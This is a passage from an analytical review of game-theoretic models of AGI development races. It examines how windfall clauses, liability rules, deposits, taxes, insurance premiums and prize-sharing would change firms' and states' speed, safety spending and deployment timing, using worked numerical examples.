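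A modest initial pledge doesn't always make it easier to win support. If d were 0.75 in this race, any pledge below 89 percent would leave the leader worse off than having no clause, because safety would improve too little to make up for the donation. A leader whose margin already lets it be fully safe has no reason to sign unless it values the donation as much as its own profits.

### Whether the winner would pay

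A pledge can fail before the race ends if a firm withdraws after learning its position. The paper finds that firms often have more reason to sign a clause once they know their positions than before, and concludes that firms that signed early would have no incentive to leave. The leader might want a smaller pledge, but would still prefer the original to none.

That conclusion is too strong for the paper's standard example. By the paper's formulas, a leader prefers pledging the whole prize to having no clause only if its safety without a clause would be at most 1 − d. If d is 0.4, a leader with a margin above 0.3 would want to leave the clause, and the margin is that large in 72 percent of races. The conclusion does hold in the more dangerous example, where capabilities lie between 0 and 0.5 and enmity is 1. No leader's safety could exceed 0.5 without a clause, so none would want to leave.

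OpenAI has already dropped a similar promise. It capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, and O'Keefe and colleagues discuss that cap as a possible variant of the windfall clause. Advisor Perspectives (2025) quotes OpenAI's explanation that the cap made sense when one dominant developer seemed likely, but not when there are many strong ones. The company completed its restructuring in October 2025 (Nolan 2025, *OpenAI completes for-profit restructuring and grants Microsoft a 27% stake*). According to eWeek's *OpenAI Restructures Into For-Profit Company, Retains Nonprofit Control*, removing the cap let it raise money like other large technology firms. In the model, firms are more willing to sign when they have more competitors, but the clause there binds all of them, whereas the cap bound only OpenAI.

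A winner may also refuse to pay after its system has worked. By then the pledge has already made the race safer, so the winner gains nothing more by honoring it, and it may be powerful enough to obstruct the courts. The paper argues that firms gain so much from a working clause that they have a strong incentive to find credible ways to commit themselves in advance, but this incentive doesn't provide a way to make the winner pay.

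O'Keefe and colleagues offer more practical answers. Firms could choose courts with wide reach and reliable enforcement, give the organizations that distribute the money a stake in the company, and agree to pay their legal fees. The distributors could also get access to any AI system that would give the winner an advantage in court. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that these measures might not be enough against one of the most powerful organizations in the world.

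Doubt about payment weakens the clause even if the winner eventually pays, because firms choose their safety beforehand. If they think there is a 50% chance that the winner will honor a pledge of half the prize, the pledge affects them like a certain pledge of a quarter. In the example with an enmity of 1, a margin of 0.2 and a d of 0.2, safety rises from 0.2 to only 0.25, instead of the 0.36 it would reach if firms were sure of payment.

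## Races to deploy first: when a shared catastrophe does not deter

In the models so far, firms choose how much to spend or how careful to be. Firms also have to decide when to release their systems, and one that expects a rival to release first may release its own before it is ready. *The Suicide Region* (Tan, 2025) models that decision as a game between two rivals that would both suffer if an AGI caused a catastrophe. In this model, the shared danger doesn't delay either rival, but a liability on whichever one deploys would.

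The game belongs to an older literature on pre-emption, which means acting early to keep a rival from acting first. In *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, Fudenberg and Tirole (1985) found that when two firms can each adopt a new technology, the threat of pre-emption leaves both with the same payoff, because the firm that goes first adopts too early and loses what it would have gained from being first.

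### The loss that cancels

Tan's players are states, chiefly the US and China, but the same payoffs could describe two companies. The first to deploy an AGI is the leader and the other is the follower. The leader pays a development cost, I. With probability q, which the paper calls π, the AGI is aligned, meaning that it does what people intend, and the leader collects the prize, V. Otherwise it causes a catastrophe that costs each player D. If the follower gets nothing from a success, the expected payoffs are

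leader: qV − (1 − q)D − I

follower: −(1 − q)D.

The follower loses D in a catastrophe even though it deployed nothing. A player comparing the two roles therefore finds the same expected loss in both, and the loss cancels. Leading is better once qV exceeds I. The prize grows over time, with random ups and downs, and deployment starts when it reaches

V = I/q.

Suppose I is 1, q is 0.8 and D is 10. Deployment starts at a prize of 1.25, and would still start there if D were 1,000. (The numerical examples here, and the effects of any charge Tan doesn't propose, are worked out from his payoffs.) The result holds even if the players have different amounts to lose, since each compares only its own payoffs.

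Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where a state that holds back can expect to avoid the war. If waiting kept the follower safe in the AGI race, its payoff from waiting would be zero, and the threshold for deployment would be [I + (1 − q)D]/q, or 3.75. Doubling D would raise the threshold to 6.25, so a worse catastrophe would deter more.

The leader also breaks even at a prize of 3.75. Between 1.25 and 3.75, a player deploys even though it expects a net loss, and Tan calls this range the suicide region. At a prize of 2, the leader expects 1.6 − 2 − 1 = −1.4 and the follower expects −2. Both would be better off if nobody deployed, but each would rather lead than follow. The region is (1 − q)D/q wide, which is 2.5 here, so it grows with the size of the catastrophe. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* puts this more plainly by saying that states accept the risk of ruin because they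 regard certain defeat as worse.

### Charging only the leader

A planner who added up both players' payoffs would count the catastrophe twice, once for each player, and would therefore wait until the prize reached [I + 2(1 − q)D]/q, which is 6.25 in the example.

Tan proposes a private liability that falls on the leader alone. If the leader owes L when its AGI turns out to be misaligned, its payoff falls by (1 − q)L while the follower's stays the same. Nothing cancels this charge, and deployment starts at

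V = [I + (1 − q)L]/q.

This matches the planner's value when L = 2D. Tan calls the result the double liability rule. Normally, an injurer would need to pay only for the harm it does to others, because it already takes its own loss into account. Here the leader's own loss doesn't affect its decision, because it would suffer the same loss if it were the follower, so the liability has to equal both players' losses combined.

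| Charge after a catastrophe | Deployment starts at | Leader breaks even at |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.25 | 3.75 |
| 10 from the leader | 3.75 | 6.25 |
| 20 from the leader | 6.25 | 8.75 |
| 10 from each player | 1.25 | 6.25 |

If the prize doubled every year and q stayed the same, raising the starting value from 1.25 to 6.25 would delay deployment by about 2.3 years. But q would rise during the delay. Tan assumes that safety improves with research time, with diminishing returns. Under his formula, reaching a q of 0.9 takes 43 percent more research time in total than reaching 0.8.

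An equal penalty on both players cancels just as D does. It leaves the starting value at 1.25 and only increases the leader's expected loss. Shared liability for the full amount likewise left the value of winning unchanged in the Tullock contest. It improved safety in the race by Armstrong and colleagues, but each team there chose its own level of risk, whereas in Tan's basic game the chance of catastrophe is the same whoever leads.

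### When the rival seems less careful

Tan also considers a player that thinks its rival's system is more dangerous than its own. Suppose it gives its own system a 0.8 chance of being aligned and its rival's a 0.75 chance. As a follower, it would face a 25 percent chance of catastrophe instead of 20 percent, so leading is worth an extra 0.05 × 10 = 0.5. The prize at which it deploys falls from 1.25 to 0.625. If it put its rival's chance at 0.7, it would deploy however small the prize was.

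Tan calls this extra motive the saviour premium and sees it in the leaders of AI companies, such as Elon Musk, who presented xAI as a corrective to its competitors. Both players can have it at once, although at most one can be right. The premium grows with D, so a worse catastrophe makes a distrustful player deploy sooner.

Tan therefore doubts that a limited disaster would slow the race. It might convince the players that a full catastrophe would be worse than they had thought, but this belief would either leave their pace unchanged or speed them up. The disaster would help only if governments responded by changing the payoffs.

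An equal penalty also makes a distrustful player deploy sooner, because it has to pay when its rival's system fails. With a penalty of 10 on each, the player that puts its rival's chance at 0.75 would deploy at any prize above zero. Charging only the leader still delays deployment, but the charge must be larger than Tan's rule implies. A liability of 20 raises this player's starting value to about 5.6, and a liability of 22.5 is needed to raise it to 6.25.

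### What doubling the liability leaves out

Tan writes that a liability of 2D eliminates the suicide region, but he measures that region against the planner's value. The leader still deploys at a private loss over a range as wide as before, because liability also raises the leader's break-even value. At a liability of 20, that range runs from 6.25 to 8.75. Deployment there is worthwhile for the planner, who doesn't count the liability payment as a loss because someone else receives the money.

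The players gain little from such a rule. When deployment starts, each has an expected payoff of −2, with or without a liability of 20. The later prize is larger, but the expected charge on the leader offsets the increase.

Compensation paid to the follower would work better than Tan's rule, which leaves the follower's payoff unchanged. Courts normally award damages to the injured party. If the leader had to compensate the follower in full for its loss of 10, waiting would be safe again and the follower's payoff would be zero. Deployment would start at 6.25 with half the liability that Tan's rule requires. The leader would also break even at 6.25, so neither player would deploy at an expected loss. However, no court could easily enforce such a debt between states.

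Tan's planner also leaves out bystanders. It adds up only the two players' losses, which is why the rule doubles D. If a catastrophe also caused losses of 60 to everyone else, the total loss would be 80. The liability would then have to be 80 instead of 20, and deployment should wait for a prize of 21.25. Full compensation to the follower and the bystanders, 70 in total, would have the same effect on timing. A race with more players would also need a larger liability, since each extra player adds D to the total loss.

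### Deposits paid before deployment

The leader would have to deposit the money before deploying. Tan suggests placing it with an independent custodian in an escrow account, or with a separate legal entity through a catastrophe bond. Either would keep the money out of the leader's reach. The leader would lose it for deploying without an independent safety certificate, whether or not a catastrophe followed.

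This doesn't match Tan's equation, in which the leader pays only if its AGI is misaligned. That has probability 1 − q, or one in five in the example. If the leader instead lost its deposit whenever it deployed without certification, a deposit of 2(1 − q)D, or 4, would delay deployment as much as a liability of 20 does in the equation.

A deposit that is refunded on certification gives a developer a strong reason to meet the inspector's standard, but none to exceed it or to wait longer once certified. Suppose that an inspector certifies any system with a q of at least 0.95. A certified leader would deploy once the prize reached 1.05, although a planner with such a system would wait until it reached 2.11. A negligence rule has the same weakness when courts set the standard of care too low.

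Tan accepts that nobody could deposit twice the cost of global ruin, but replies that the rule is most useful for disasters that society would survive, such as severe economic disruption or the failure of critical infrastructure, where D is finite and regulators could try to estimate it. He adds that a smaller liability still helps. In the example, each unit raises the starting value by 0.25. But the effect depends on how dangerous the leader thinks its system is. If the leader believed q was 0.95, each unit would add only about 0.05, so an overconfident developer would hardly respond to a partial liability.

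His answer to the problem of collection is that a court doesn't need to collect anything after a catastrophe if the leader has already forfeited its deposit. That works if the leader loses the deposit when it deploys. But in the equation the leader pays only after its AGI has failed, and the loss means nothing to a leader that hasn't survived.

Tan also argues that a leader can't tell in advance how likely a failure is to be survivable, so it can't safely ignore the liability on the grounds that nobody will be left to pay. He adds that certification should reduce both survivable and unsurvivable disasters, because he expects both to come from the same misalignment. The first point is less persuasive than the second, because a leader too uncertain to separate the two kinds of disaster would also struggle to estimate q and D, which it must do to respond to the liability as the model predicts.

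### Sharing the prize

The other remedy gives the follower a share of the prize, for instance through a windfall clause. If the follower receives a share z when the AGI works, deployment starts at

V = I/[q(1 − 2z)].

The share counts twice because it takes from the leader and gives to the follower. Tan finds that deployment starts at the planner's value when

z = (1 − q)D/[I + 2(1 − q)D],

which is 0.4 in the example. The share has to be larger when the catastrophe is worse. If D were 100, it would be 0.49.

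Sharing the prize eliminates the range in which the leader deploys at a loss, which Tan's liability never does. At a share of 0.4, the leader's break-even value is also 6.25, and both players expect zero at that value instead of −2. They should therefore prefer sharing the prize to forfeiting deposits, at least before either knows that it will lead.

With an equal split, neither player would deploy just to avoid being second. The leader would wait until the prize reached 7.5, when it would expect a profit. The planner would deploy earlier. Tan considers the delay a worthwhile safety margin, because nobody knows the true values of q and D, and deploying late does far less harm than a catastrophe.

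He recommends combining the two remedies because each leaves part of the problem in place. Liability makes unsafe deployment more expensive, but the winner still takes everything, so a leader may accept the liability to gain total dominance. Sharing reduces the need to be first but doesn't penalize unsafe deployment. The combinations in the next table all delay deployment until the prize reaches 6.25.

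| Follower's share | Liability on the leader | Leader breaks even at |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 8.75 |
| 0.1 | 15 | 8.33 |
| 0.2 | 10 | 7.81 |
| 0.3 | 5 | 7.14 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 6.25 |

Each tenth of the prize that goes to the follower reduces the required liability by 5. Combining a shared prize with liability could therefore make the deposit more affordable, but even a fifth of the value of an AGI would be an enormous transfer to a rival. The windfall clause in its original form would instead give the money to good causes, which the rival might not value.

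### If each side expects the other to wait

Tan's cancellation depends on comparing leading with following, so it assumes that somebody will deploy. A player sure that its rival would wait would instead compare leading with a payoff of zero, and it wouldn't deploy until the prize reached 3.75.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each develop AGI at either a baseline or an accelerated pace. The first to succeed gets A and the second gets B, but both lose c if either has accelerated. If only one country accelerates, the other wins with probability x, which is less than a half. A country that accelerates alone therefore gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) in expectation and loses c.

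If A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.3, the gain is 16. When c is below 16, each country accelerates whatever the other does. When c is above 16, each accelerates only if it expects the other to. The shared cost matters here because the countries can avoid it entirely if both hold back.

Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again each round until one of them develops AGI. In this version, restraint is easier to sustain if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round and if careful development brings greater benefits in the meantime. Root (2026) likewise concludes in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* that adding cumulative existential risk to a race model could create conditions for cooperation.

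The forum post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* calculates how likely a disaster must be for a mutual pause to be stable. If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, a 10 percent chance is enough. This condition is the same as Tan's break-even value, except that it leaves out development costs. The post treats verification and assurance as the hard part, since each side must be confident that the other has stopped.

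A pause is harder to maintain when the prize keeps growing. With the same figures as before, at a prize of 3.75, leading is worth zero and following is worth −2. A player that expects its rival to deploy at that point would do better to deploy slightly earlier, and so would the rival. The same reasoning applies at each earlier point, back to a prize of 1.25. Fudenberg and Tirole find that late adoption can still be an equilibrium, but only if the gain from pre-empting is small enough, which is unlikely when the winner takes everything.

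Tan expects monitoring to help in the early stages for a similar reason. A leader that can see its rival is years away need not pre-empt it and can wait until deployment is profitable. But near the end of the race, a player that sees its rival about to deploy may rush out an unsafe system first. He therefore recommends pairing monitoring with a shared prize.

An equal penalty is more useful if the players already trust each other to wait. Charging each player 10 raises the prize at which breaking a mutual pause becomes profitable from 3.75 to 6.25. Charging only the leader 10 has the same effect, and it also raises the prize at which players deploy when trust fails, from 1.25 to 3.75. The two rules compared the same way in Roussel and colleagues' model of the choice between racing and pausing.

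### A fee that pays for safety research

Liability and prize-sharing both need an authority that can impose them, and the states in Tan's game have no such authority above them. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) proposes a voluntary broker instead. The broker would help AI developers share computing power, data and research, charge a fee for each deal, and spend the money on alignment research.

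Sharing resources speeds up the race, so the fee would equal the extra expected harm from the acceleration. Developers would pay it as long as using the broker cost them less than arranging deals themselves. Those that bypassed the broker would lose access to future deals. Both parties to a deal pay, regardless of which one later deploys, so the fee itself doesn't affect the choice between leading and following. Instead, it funds research that raises q, which lowers the leader's break-even value until the suicide region closes.

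Kapelko proves that this happens in finite time, assuming the follower gets some share of the prize. With a share of 0.1 and the costs in the example, the region closes once q reaches 98.75 percent. If the follower gets nothing, which Tan considers close to the truth for AGI, the region never closes while any risk remains. Even when the region would eventually close, a developer might deploy before it does, so the broker would have to start work well before AGI is near.

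The result also requires that the research improve safety without making AI systems much more capable. In the simpler version of Kapelko's model, if too much of the money goes to safety work that also increases capabilities, no number of deals can close the region before the leader deploys. In the stricter version, if any of the research increases capabilities, enough deals make the race harder to win, because capabilities then grow faster than safety. Kapelko suggests funding only projects whose results have a low measured correlation with general capabilities, but acknowledges that researchers still disagree about how to judge some of the main kinds of safety work.

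## Races in which firms choose how fast and how far to go

The rivals in Tan's model decide only when to deploy, and a loss they share does not affect that decision. AI companies also choose how fast to develop their systems, how much to spend on safety and when to stop making them more powerful. Three models from 2026 cover these choices. None of them is about liability, so the effects of taxes, premiums and damages described below come from adding those charges to the models' payoffs.

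### When firms stop advancing

Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that improve their technology at the same steady speed until each decides to stop for good. A firm earns more as its own technology improves and less as its rival's does. A disaster would permanently end both firms' profits. The risk of disaster at any moment, called the hazard, depends only on the leading firm's technology. The danger comes from developing new technology, so it ends once both firms stop, and they keep earning from the technology they have.

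A firm that considers going further compares the proportional gain in its profit with the hazard. It advances as long as

(increase in annual profit from another year of development) / (annual profit) > hazard.

Suppose a firm earns 10 a year and another year of development would raise that by 1, a proportional gain of 0.10. If the hazard is 0.11 a year, it exceeds that gain and the firm stops. At a discount rate of 5 percent, earning 10 a year forever is worth 200. Another month of development would add profits worth 1.67 but bring a 0.9 percent chance of losing the 200, an expected loss of 1.83.

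Fudenberg and Koh apply this rule to a firm that wrongly believes its rival has just stopped, and so overestimates the profit from advancing. The point where even that firm would stop is a ceiling. If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, neither goes past the ceiling in any equilibrium, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will stop too. At least one firm always gets as far as a monopolist would.

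The next table adds three charges to the example.

| Charge | Gain from another month | Expected loss | Proportional gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.67 | 1.83 | 0.100 |
| Profit tax of 20 percent | 1.33 | 1.47 | 0.100 |
| Fixed premium of 2 a year | 1.67 | 1.47 | 0.125 |
| Damages of 40 after a disaster | 1.67 | 2.20 | 0.083 |

The tax changes no decision because it cuts every payoff in the model by a fifth, both what a firm could gain and what it could lose. A firm may race until disaster strikes if it learns late that its rival has stopped, or suspects that its rival never will, and a profit tax wouldn't prevent this. For the same reason, a prize tax had no effect in the precipice model when enmity was 1.

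The premium makes the firm more willing to advance. It reduces annual profit from 10 to 8 but leaves the gain from advancing at 1, so the firm has 160 to lose instead of 200. At a hazard of 0.11, the firm continues when it would have stopped without the premium.

Damages have the opposite effect because they give the firm more to lose. Damages of L add rL to annual profit in the denominator, where r is the discount rate, so the proportional gain falls to 1/(10 + 0.05 × 40), or 0.083. At a hazard of 0.09, a firm without a charge would still advance, while a firm facing these damages would already have stopped.

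### Which premiums make firms bolder

The premium has this effect only if the firm keeps paying it after it stops developing, and if a disaster ends the payments. If the firm's owners still owed the premium after a disaster, they would lose the full 10 a year, and the proportional gain would stay at 0.10. A flat charge that firms owe whatever happens is therefore neutral here, as it was in the Tullock contest while both firms stayed in.

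A premium that the firm pays only while developing slows it down. Stopping then saves the firm 2 a year, which reduces the proportional gain to (1 − 0.05 × 2)/10 = 0.09. An annual license fee for training more powerful models would work this way, while a fee for the right to keep selling existing models would make firms bolder.

Insurers could also tie the premium to the hazard. An insurer that covered the damages of 40 and charged their expected cost would collect 4.4 a year from a firm developing at a hazard of 0.11, and nothing once the firm had stopped. The firm would then stop at a hazard of 0.083, as it would if it had no insurance and owed the damages itself. If the insurer charged a fixed 2 a year instead, the firm would continue until the hazard reached 0.125. Compulsory insurance could therefore make this race more dangerous if insurers can't observe what developers are doing.

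### How well the charges fit the model

The profit tax satisfies the assumptions of Fudenberg and Koh's model. The premium does too, provided that every firm, even one far behind, still earns a positive profit after paying it. Their comparison of profit functions then implies that a fixed premium never moves the ceiling or the monopolist's stopping point earlier, and usually moves them later. The model does not cover a premium larger than a firm's profit, because the firm would want to close and the model does not let firms exit.

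Damages fit the model less well because Fudenberg and Koh assume that firms get nothing after a disaster, whereas damages must be paid by a parent company or from other assets that survive it. If both firms owe the full 40, their decisions change just as they would if each firm earned an extra 2 a year until disaster strikes.

Fixed damages deter firms less as profits grow. When a firm earns 100 a year and would gain 10 by advancing, damages of 40 lower the proportional gain only from 0.10 to 0.098. The model also assumes that a firm's reason to advance weakens, relative to the hazard, as its technology improves. If profits grow fast and the hazard grows slowly, fixed damages can violate that assumption, and a firm that was right to stop might later have reason to continue.

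If only the leading firm is charged, a firm that goes on alone still owes the damages, so the calculation in the table doesn't change. But if two level firms race on together, they might each expect to pay only half the damages. Fudenberg and Koh's proof that both firms stop at the ceiling doesn't cover that case.

They also consider a technology that stays dangerous after development stops. The firm then stops when the proportional gain is no higher than

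(annual increase in the hazard) / (discount rate + hazard).

If the hazard is 0.11 and another year of development would raise it by 0.018, the right-hand side is 0.018/0.16, or about 0.11, so a firm with a proportional gain of 0.10 stops. If the permanent hazard were 0.05 higher, the right-hand side would fall to 0.086 and the firm would continue. Fudenberg and Koh call this a "nothing left to lose" effect, because firms already facing severe danger have less future profit to protect. The charges change the proportional gain in this version exactly as before, and the fixed premium works through a similar mechanism, since it also reduces the future profit at stake.

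### A smaller market and a less decisive lead

Two of Fudenberg and Koh's examples suggest that the source of a firm's profits matters more than their size. In one, each firm earns a share of a prize that grows with its technology, and the share depends on how far ahead the firm is. The prize's initial size doesn't affect the ceiling. With prize growth of 0.3, a sensitivity to the lead of 1, and a hazard that starts at 0.2 and grows at a rate of 0.4, the firms stop by 3.5 units of technology. They would stop at 1.0 if they split the market evenly regardless of who led.

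In the other example, better technology lowers production costs, and a smaller market makes firms go further. Firms in a large market already earn good margins, so another cut in costs adds proportionally less to their profits. If the highest price any buyer would pay falls from 5 to 4 and the hazard is constant at 0.5, the ceiling rises from 0.59 to 0.81. A sales tax of 1 per unit would reduce these firms' revenue in the same way, so it would also make them go further, although a tax on their profits would not.

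A proportional profit tax is also neutral in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, where firms can pause and resume. Whether they race or hold back depends on how quickly their profits grow with technology, how dangerous the technology is and how fast safety improves. A tax that takes the same fraction of every profit doesn't change any of these.

### Speed and safety from the same budget

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) centers on how each firm divides scarce resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed makes a firm more likely to reach AGI first, while spending on safety lowers the risk of "doom", the paper's word for an existential catastrophe, but delays AGI.

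They find that the shift toward speed in a more divided industry brings AGI sooner and makes doom more likely if AGI arrives. UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the paper's authors work, describes this as a collective-action problem, because a firm that prefers a slower race can't easily slow down alone.

The model also has a critical market size. When there are fewer firms than this, reaching AGI has a positive expected value for a firm. When there are more, the expected value is negative but firms race anyway, much as in Tan's suicide region. In the UChicago Harris account, Dziuda gives the same reason for racing, which is that doom would hurt a firm whether or not it took part.

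Suppose, with figures not taken from the paper, that safe AGI is worth 100 to the winner, doom is worth −200 to every firm, and the chance of doom is 40 percent. The winner expects 60 − 80 = −20, while a firm that loses to an equally dangerous rival expects −80. If a tax took half the prize, the winner would expect 30 − 80 = −50, which is still better than losing. If only the winner were liable for doom, the liability would have to exceed 150 before a firm preferred to lose.

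More resources per firm always bring AGI forward, but their effect on safety reverses once the number of competitors passes the critical size. When there are few competitors, extra resources can make doom less likely because firms have room to spend on safety as well as speed. A flat charge that firms paid out of their development budgets would delay AGI, but below the critical size it would also make AGI more dangerous when it came. If the charge drove some firms out, the risk would fall again because there would be fewer competitors. Dziuda similarly suggests that governments could limit the number of competitors and support those that remain, rather than always taxing or restricting resources.

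### Whether the prize changes the division

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' main results concern the number of firms and their resources, not the size of the prize. A simple version of the same trade-off shows how the prize could matter. Suppose each firm's chance of winning is its share of total spending on speed, and the chance that the winner's system causes doom is the fraction of the winner's budget spent on speed. The table shows that fraction for two equal firms and a prize of 100.

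| Cost of doom to each firm | No charge | Half the prize taxed | Winner owes 100 after doom | Both owe 100 after doom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the lost prize | 33% | 33% | 17% | 20% |
| Another 100 besides the prize | 20% | 14% | 12.5% | 14% |

The prize makes no difference if it is all a firm has to lose, because a tax then shrinks the gain and the loss alike. If doom would also cost each firm another 100, the tax reduces only what the firm hopes to gain, and that other loss weighs more heavily in its decision. Damages work in both cases, as long as doom leaves a court that can collect them. (This sketch ignores when AGI arrives and has no critical market size, but it agrees with the paper about fragmentation. With five firms and the extra loss of 100, the fraction rises from 20 to 29 percent.)

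The size of the prize also matters in an earlier model by one of the paper's authors. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, lets players choose how tightly to restrict a risky technology. The least restricted system sets the risk of a catastrophe for everyone, while looser restrictions improve a player's own chance of winning. By his condition for an equilibrium, the pressure on two players to loosen restrictions is proportional to

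v/(2 + v),

where v is the prize as a multiple of what a catastrophe would cost a player. If v is 1, halving the prize reduces the pressure by 40 percent. If v is 100, halving it reduces the pressure by only 2 percent, because the prize is then most of what a player would lose. The same formula implies that making every player pay damages equal to its own loss from the catastrophe would have exactly the same effect as halving the prize.

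Polborn also finds that every player ends up as reckless as the one that values winning most. A careful player can't lower a risk that someone else sets, so it gives up safety for a better chance of winning. Taxing some players therefore achieves nothing if another player, perhaps in a different country, values the prize just as much and pays no tax.

The two models give different results on competition. Polborn concludes that two rivals are more dangerous than a larger field, because a small gain in one player's strength is less likely to decide a contest among many. But by his own condition, two is the most dangerous number only if the prize is worth less than the loss from a catastrophe.

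### How much of the speed comes from the prize

Gan quantifies the incentive to race for labs that choose how much computing power to devote to making their models more capable. The race begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at any lab would wipe out every lab's business. Each surviving lab keeps a business worth B, and one of them also wins the prize, V.

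Going slower gives safety research more time, which lowers the risk. A lab accepts another month's delay only if the month reduces the cumulative hazard by at least a certain amount, which Gan calls a hurdle. For N equal labs, the hurdle is

Nr + κ(N − 1)w.

Here r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much arriving early improves a lab's odds of winning the prize, and w = V/(V + NB) is the prize's share of everything the labs have at stake. A lab with a higher hurdle develops faster.

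With three labs and a prize worth as much as their three businesses combined, the hurdle is 8.3 percent a month. Impatience accounts for 0.25 points of this, and competition for the prize accounts for 7.5. The remaining 0.50 points arise because each lab counts only a third of the danger its speed adds, which Gan calls the hazard externality. If the industry set one speed for all three labs, the hurdle would be 0.25 percent a month. The industry would take 69 months instead of 18, and the chance of a catastrophe would be 6 percent instead of 75 percent.

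The share of that gap in risk that Gan attributes to the contest depends on the order in which he removes the causes. Removing the contest first lowers the risk to 12 percent, which closes 91 percent of the gap. If he first makes each lab count all the danger it adds, the risk falls to 33 percent, and removing the contest then closes the remaining 39 percent of the gap. The average of the two shares is 65 percent. The causes reinforce each other because a lab that ignores two thirds of the danger gives three times as much weight to any private gain from speed.

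These figures describe a hypothetical scenario. Gan takes the 75 percent risk and the 18 months from a forecasting group's worked example, and he assumes that racing labs put half their computing power into research. He then chooses κ to make this split the equilibrium, so the contest's large contribution to the hurdle follows mostly from his assumption about speed. If the risk at full speed is 25 percent instead, the contest accounts for 69 percent of the gap when he removes it first, 20 percent when he removes it second, and 44 percent on average.

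### Cutting the prize or the rest of the business

A charge affects speed in this model mainly by changing w. Gan calculates the race for w at 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75, and each value corresponds to a different charge.

| Charge | Prize's share (w) | Hurdle (% a month) | Computing power for research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 8.3 | 50% | 75% |
| Tax of two thirds on the prize alone | 0.25 | 4.5 | 8% | 49% |
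| Equal tax on the prize and the business | 0.50 | 8.3 | 50% | 75% |
| Flat charge of two thirds of B | 0.75 | 12.0 | 95% | 81% |

Taxing the prize alone slows the labs sharply. Taxing everything they own at the same rate has no effect, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model. The flat charge, which each lab pays only if the industry survives, makes the prize a larger share of what the lab has left, so the labs put as much computing power into research as the model allows.

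Taxing only the prize is harder than taxing total profits, because the tax collector would need to separate the prize from the rest of the business. If the tax also fell on ordinary revenue, it would have less effect on speed. Making the same prize depend less on arriving first would avoid this difficulty. Halving this dependence, κ, slows the labs as much as halving the prize, w, so rules that helped customers switch to a later model could slow the labs as much as a large tax.

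A prize tax has a smaller effect if AI is less dangerous. In the scenario with a 25 percent risk, halving w would lower the hurdle by less than a third, from 1.7 to about 1.2 percent a month, compared with almost half in the main scenario.

Damages also slow the labs by increasing what they stand to lose. If each lab owed damages of 2B after any catastrophe, the contest's part of the hurdle would fall from 7.5 to 3.75 percent, the same as with the two-thirds tax on the prize. Own-harm liability for the same amount would deter more, even though each lab's average bill would be only a third as large. With a 75 percent risk, a lab that owes damages for its rivals' failures would probably have to pay anyway, so going faster adds less to its expected bill. Leaving discounting aside, a small increase in a lab's own hazard raises its expected damages 1.8 times as much under own-harm liability as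 when every lab owes the full amount.

A charge on one lab achieves much less than a charge on all of them. UChicago Harris reports that in the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, competitors should slow down when one firm credibly commits to a slower and safer approach. In Gan's calibration, they slow down only partly. If one lab cuts its research to the level that would be best for the industry, the other two cut theirs from 50 to 35 percent of computing power, and the risk falls from 75 to 57 percent.

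Labs in this model can't respond to liability by taking more care, since Gan fixes safety research at 5 percent of computing power. He calculates that requiring every lab to spend 25 percent lowers the risk to 54 percent, but racing labs increase their capability research from 50 to 75 percent of computing power because development has become less dangerous. Damages that made labs more careful could also lead them to speed up, although they would give the labs more to lose by doing so.

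### When a charge slows a firm

In Gan's model and in Fudenberg and Koh's, a firm weighs the gain from pressing on against the possible loss from a disaster. A charge slows the firm if it takes a larger fraction of the gain than of the possible loss, or if it adds damages to that loss. A charge that takes the same fraction of both has no effect, and one that takes a larger fraction of the possible loss makes the firm bolder.

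By this test, a profit tax whose rate rises with profits slows firms. Under the windfall clause that O'Keefe and colleagues proposed, a firm with $5 trillion in profits would give up about 10 percent of those profits and 20 percent of any further increase. Its proportional gain from advancing would fall by 11 percent, from 0.10 to 0.089 in the stopping example. The clause would have some effect on how far firms go, even though donations of that size hardly changed safety in the precipice model.

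Two charges can also have opposite effects on where a firm stops, and these can cancel out. Suppose a law required developers to pay a fixed insurance premium of 2 a year for as long as they operate, and also left them liable for damages of 40 that the policy didn't cover. The premium would lower a firm's potential loss from 200 to 160, and the damages would raise it back to 200. The firm would pay more than it would without the law but stop at the same point.

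## Experiments in which an unsafe winner can lose everything

The results so far depend on firms working out how a charge changes their payoffs and acting on it. Two experiments from 2026 recorded what people and language models do in a race where a careless winner can lose all its earnings, while a loser keeps its own. That penalty resembles winner-only liability, which made firms race less hard in the Tullock contest and made teams safer than shared liability did in the precipice model. Neither experiment was designed to study liability, and *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* mentions it only as something later experiments could test.

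### The race behind the experiments

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) designed the race in *To regulate or not*. In each round, two developers choose between safe development, which costs a fee, and unsafe development, which is free and s times as fast. They split a small income every round in proportion to their speed, and the first to finish takes a large prize. An unsafe developer may lose all its earnings in a disaster. The probability of this rises with the share of its steps that were unsafe, reaching p if all of them were.

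Players in this model tend to copy others in their population who earn more, so profitable strategies spread. They don't calculate an equilibrium. Some players are always safe, some are always unsafe, and conditional players start safe and then copy their rival's last move.

Suppose the prize is so large that the income from each round hardly matters. Unsafe developers finish sooner, so Han and colleagues compare earnings per round. If the whole prize is worth 1 per round at the safe speed, two safe developers earn 0.5 each and two unsafe ones earn 0.5s(1 − p). When a safe developer meets an unsafe one, it earns nothing and its rival earns s(1 − p). A population of safe developers therefore earns more than a population of unsafe ones if

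p > 1 − 1/s.

Safe play has the advantage in spreading only if it earns more against an even mix of safe and unsafe rivals, which requires

p > 1 − 1/(3s).

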